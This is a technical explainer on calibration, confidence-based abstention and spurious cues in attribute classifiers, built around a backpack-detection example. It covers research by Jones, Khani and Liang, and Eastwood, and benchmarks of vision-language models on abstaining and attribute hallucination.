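Reporting a probability lets the user decide how much weight to give each kind of error. It also makes counts more accurate. In the training data, 3,000 people on campus face the camera, and 2,700 of them carry backpacks. A classifier forced to answer yes or no would answer yes for all of them and count 3,000 backpacks, while probabilities of 0.9 add up to the correct 2,700.

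This works because the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that among images with a score of 0.9, 90% show someone who carries a backpack. But calibration holds for a particular set of images. If the camera moves to a place where the background matches the label only 20% of the time, the network still outputs 0.9 for a front view with a lawn behind the person, because the image looks the same as before. For another 3,000 such people, the probabilities again add up to 2,700, but only 600 carry backpacks. The abstention rule also fails, because it computes an expected error of 0.1 and accepts a guess that is wrong 80% of the time.

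False confidence raises the log loss on hidden images. At 20% agreement the loss averages 1.86, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that always reports 50%. Always reporting 50% gives a lower loss once agreement falls below about 73%, which is well above the level at which the cue stops being useful for a forced answer.

The engineer can discover the problem from images taken from behind, by comparing the backpacks the network detects in them with the background. The network's average confidence wouldn't reveal it, because if as many people walk past lawns as before, the outputs on front views have exactly the same distribution.

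### Low confidence is not the same as low visibility

A common way to abstain is to withhold every answer whose confidence falls below a set threshold. *Coverage* is the share of images that still get an answer. Jones and colleagues tested such thresholds on networks trained in the standard way on five datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of CheXpert grouped by pleural effusion and medical devices.

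Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On CelebA, however, accuracy on the worst group dropped, because the network was more likely to be wrong on those images when it was more confident. On Waterbirds and CheXpert, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Even when abstention helped every group, some gained more than others. On a language task, reducing coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst.

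The two-weight classifier from the section on training shows how a threshold can do harm. Suppose its attribute weight has reached 3 and its cue weight is ln 9. It classifies every visible image correctly, but its confidence varies:

| Images | Number | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, common | 3,600 | 99% | all |
| Hidden | 6,000 | 90% | 5,400 |
| Visible, rare | 400 | 69% | all |

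When the backpack is visible in a rare case, the backpack and the background push the score in opposite directions, so the score ends up near the middle. An 80% threshold therefore withholds 400 correct answers and keeps all 6,000 guesses, and accuracy on rare cases falls from 40% to zero.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy in every group when they trained the networks with Group DRO, which had already made the groups' accuracies similar. For hidden attributes, it is more direct to abstain based on a separate "not visible" output than on low confidence. That output needs to be tested separately, since a network can also be wrong about visibility.

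### What it costs to remove the cue

An engineer who expects the setting to change may want to remove the cue entirely. In the backpack data, removing it would lower accuracy by 30 percentage points on common cases and raise it by 30 points on rare cases.

Here the loss of accuracy comes from missing evidence. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious cue can lower accuracy even when every example contains all the evidence. In the paper's model, the label is *y* = θ·*z* and the cue is *s* = β·*z*, where *z* is a list of core features. The cue adds no information beyond *z*, but there are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

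Their simplest example has θ = (2, 2), β = (1, α) and one training example, *z* = (1, 0), for which *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Without the cue, the model learns the weights (2, 0), with no weight on the second feature because it is 0 in the only training example. With the cue, the model can put a weight of 1 on both the first feature and the cue, which lowers the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2. Since *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂, its predictions are then 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂. The correct weight on *z*₂ is 2, so the cue reduces the error if α is between 0 and 4 and increases it outside that range.

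In general, using the cue changes the squared error by

*w*²*B* − 2*wA*

where *w* is the learned weight on the cue. *B* is the average square of the part of the cue that depends on directions missing from the training data, and *A* is the average product of that part with the corresponding part of the label. Both averages depend on the test group, so the same cue can help one group and harm another. Balancing the data doesn't settle the matter: Khani and Liang prove that removing a cue can raise or lower the error even when cue and label are independent in both training and test data.

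They also trained a small network on 1,000 labeled CelebA photographs to predict whether a person wears lipstick, with and without the earring label as an extra input. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Group | Share of images | With earring input | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
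| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

As in the backpack calculation, the losses are on common cases and the gains are on rare ones. The first network has an extra point of average accuracy, but its accuracy falls to 66.7% if each image's earring input takes its most misleading value, while the second network's doesn't change. Even with the input removed, the earrings may still be visible in the photograph.

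The effect Khani and Liang isolate is partly due to small samples. In another experiment, on pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew. More data would not shrink the 24-point loss for backpacks, because front views do not show a person's back.

They recover most of the lost accuracy by using the network with the earring input to label 50,000 unlabeled photographs, then training a network without that input on those labels. On CelebA, this reached 83.2% accuracy overall and 58.7% on the earrings-only group. For front views, the labels would be guesses based on the campus. A network without the campus input either could not reproduce those guesses or would tie them to another cue, such as a sweatshirt.

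### Relearning the cue in a new place

The cue needn't be all or nothing. A campus that no longer goes with backpacks may go with their absence, and that would be just as informative if the classifier knew it. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, relearn the relationship from unlabeled images of the new place. They use the predictions from stable features, whose relationship with the label doesn't change between places, as a substitute for labels:

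1. Apply the stable classifier to the new images and treat its probabilities as soft labels. Equivalently, draw a provisional label *ŷ* for each image with that probability.
2. Estimate how often the provisional labels are right when the attribute is present (ε₁) and when it is absent (ε₀). The stable classifier's own probabilities are enough for this.
3. Train a second classifier to predict *ŷ* from the cue alone.
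4. Correct its output for the errors in the provisional labels:

   P(*y* = 1 | cue) = (P(*ŷ* = 1 | cue) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

5. Add the log-odds from the stable features to the corrected log-odds from the cue, and subtract the log-odds of the attribute's overall frequency.

The method requires three conditions. The relationship between the stable features and the label must be the same in every place. Within each place, the stable features and the cue must be independent among images with the same label (the paper calls them *complementary*). The stable features must also be informative enough to make the provisional labels better than chance.

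For backpacks, the stable feature has three values: a visible backpack, a visible bare back, and hidden. The stable classifier assigns them probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.5. Its provisional labels are always right on visible images and right half the time on hidden ones, so ε₀ and ε₁ are both 0.7. Suppose only 20% of people on the new campus carry backpacks and 80% of people elsewhere do. On campus, the share of provisional "yes" labels is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38. The correction gives (0.38 + 0.7 − 1)/0.4 = 0.2, which matches the true rate. The classifier now predicts "no" for front views on campus and "yes" elsewhere, which raises its accuracy from 52% to 88% without new labels.

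The method can therefore still work on an image that hides the attribute, as long as other images from the new place show it. If none do, the provisional labels are no better than chance, ε₀ + ε₁ equals 1, and the correction divides by zero. No other formula could help, because the unlabeled front views would look the same whether backpacks were more or less common on campus than elsewhere. If only a few images show the attribute, the method works in principle but needs more data. Eastwood and colleagues give its statistical efficiency relative to true labels as ε₀ + ε₁ − 1, which in this example is the share of images that show the attribute, 40%.

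The other two conditions can also fail in ways specific to visibility. If fewer people carry backpacks in the new place overall, a person seen from the front no longer has a 50% chance of carrying one, so the "hidden" value isn't stable. If the campus cameras mostly film faces and the street cameras mostly film backs, visibility depends on the background, and the features aren't complementary.

The engineer can avoid both problems by counting how many of the visible images from each background show a backpack, then using that share for the hidden images from the same background. If 20 of 100 visible campus images show backpacks, the estimated share is 20%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. This method still assumes that people filmed from the front carry backpacks as often as those filmed from behind. That assumption would fail if a camera filmed students from the front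 as they arrived and tourists from behind as they left, and the engineer could not detect the failure from unlabeled images.

The experiments support the method, but not for hidden attributes. In one synthetic test, the stable feature matched the label 75% of the time. The cue matched it 95% and 70% of the time in two training settings, but only 10% of the time in the new one. In the new setting, standard training gave 9.9% accuracy, while the stable predictor scored 74.7% before adaptation and 89.2% after it, close to the maximum of 90%. On coloured digits, adaptation raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a network trained with labels from the new setting.

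The gains were smaller on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points in each style. All the methods did about equally well on a set of tissue images. The method also worked in a second synthetic test that violated complementarity, so that condition may be stricter than necessary. In the synthetic and digit tests, the stable feature was noisy but present in every example, so these experiments did not test the backpack result, which was derived from the formula.

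### Vision-language models as attribute classifiers

A town could also skip training and use a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written question as input. Such a model can reply in words that a photo doesn't show the answer, but it is harder to ensure that it does so for the right photos.

Tripathi's benchmark, from March 2026, allows three answers: visibly true, visibly false and abstain. It contains 100 families of questions. Each family has a photo, a second photo taken after one physical change, such as moving an object out of the way, and two wordings of the question with opposite answers. That makes four combinations, and the main score uses three of them, or 300 items per model. These are the six highest-scoring of the nine models:

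| Model | Abstentions | Accuracy when answering (%) | Confidence ranking | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 83.1 | 0.144 | 0.728 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 80.4 | 0.394 | 0.727 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 79.4 | −0.106 | 0.678 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 85.1 | 0.237 | 0.625 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 68.4 | 0.374 | 0.570 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25 | 61.8 | 0.087 | 0.505 |

The confidence ranking is positive if a model's more confident answers are more often right. It is slightly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a confidence threshold would tend to remove that model's more accurate answers. Six of the nine models did better when the question was reworded than when the photo was changed.

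The overall score is a poor measure of whether a model abstains when it should, because "abstain" is never the correct answer on the 300 scored items. GPT-5 was the most accurate model when it answered, but its 78 abstentions lowered its score. The scoring formula also discourages abstention. A correct answer earns the model's stated confidence, a wrong one earns nothing and an abstention earns 0.25. A model that is right with probability *q* and reports *q* as its confidence has an expected score of *q*². The likelier of two answers has a *q* of at least 0.5, so choosing it scores at least 0.25 on average. Always reporting 100% confidence would score even better. The benchmark includes photos for which abstaining is correct, but the headline results leave them out.

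Shukla and Sonalkar (2026) provide evidence on hidden attributes in *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models*. They tested models on 5,000 clothing photographs with 18 attributes, 16 of which allow the answer "NA". Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 70.8% at naming attributes that were present and visible, but 22.0% at recognising when "NA" was correct. Giving it a budget for extra reasoning didn't raise the "NA" score (20.9%). GPT-5 had the best "NA" score, at 37.1%.

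These scores suggest that such models find it harder to recognise that an attribute isn't visible than to identify one that is. However, "NA" also covers attributes that don't exist, such as jacket fabric when the person isn't wearing a jacket.

A model can also answer only part of a question. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) includes a method for writing test questions that ask about a visible property and an unknown one together. The correct response describes the visible property and states that the other can't be determined from the image. For example, it might be "The person is wearing a red coat; the picture doesn't show whether they have a backpack."

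Models also make mistakes when the evidence is in view. In *attribute hallucination*, a model recognises an object but asserts a property the object doesn't have, such as calling a denim jacket leather. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, asked three small open models yes/no questions about attributes that annotators had marked as absent. The models wrongly answered "yes" to 32–47% of the questions about colour, 16–26% of those about material and 26–33% of those about an object's state.

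Zhang and colleagues conclude that the visual signal accounts for most of these errors, rather than habits of language. The language explanation is popular, and holds that such models answer "leather", for instance, because jackets in text are often leather. To test it, the researchers asked each question twice, once with the photo and once with a plain grey image, and recorded how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no". This preference had a rank correlation with the errors of 0.76–0.84 with the photo, but only 0.07–0.18 with the grey image.

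The comparison provides only limited evidence. When the correct answer is "no", the model errs exactly when it prefers "yes" with the photo, so a high correlation is guaranteed. The weak correlation with the grey image is more informative, but it can't show whether the model uses shortcuts within the picture. A grey image removes the lawn along with the backpack, so a model that infers backpacks from lawns would appear to rely on vision in this test.

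Zhang and colleagues also tried having models abstain on questions about material when their reliability in separating "yes" from "no" for the attribute word fell below a threshold. For one model, abstaining on 14.2% of the questions cut the false-positive rate from 15.7% to 10.2%. A stricter threshold cut it to 4.8% but left 45.5% unanswered. If the abstention and false-positive rates refer to the same questions, the first threshold is worthwhile when an abstention is less than about 0.39 times as bad as a false positive, and moving to the stricter one is worthwhile only when it is less than about 0.17 times as bad. Under this method, the model abstains on difficult words, such as "rubber", rather than on particular photographs, so it could skip a question about a clearly visible tyre and still answer one about an object that the photo hides.
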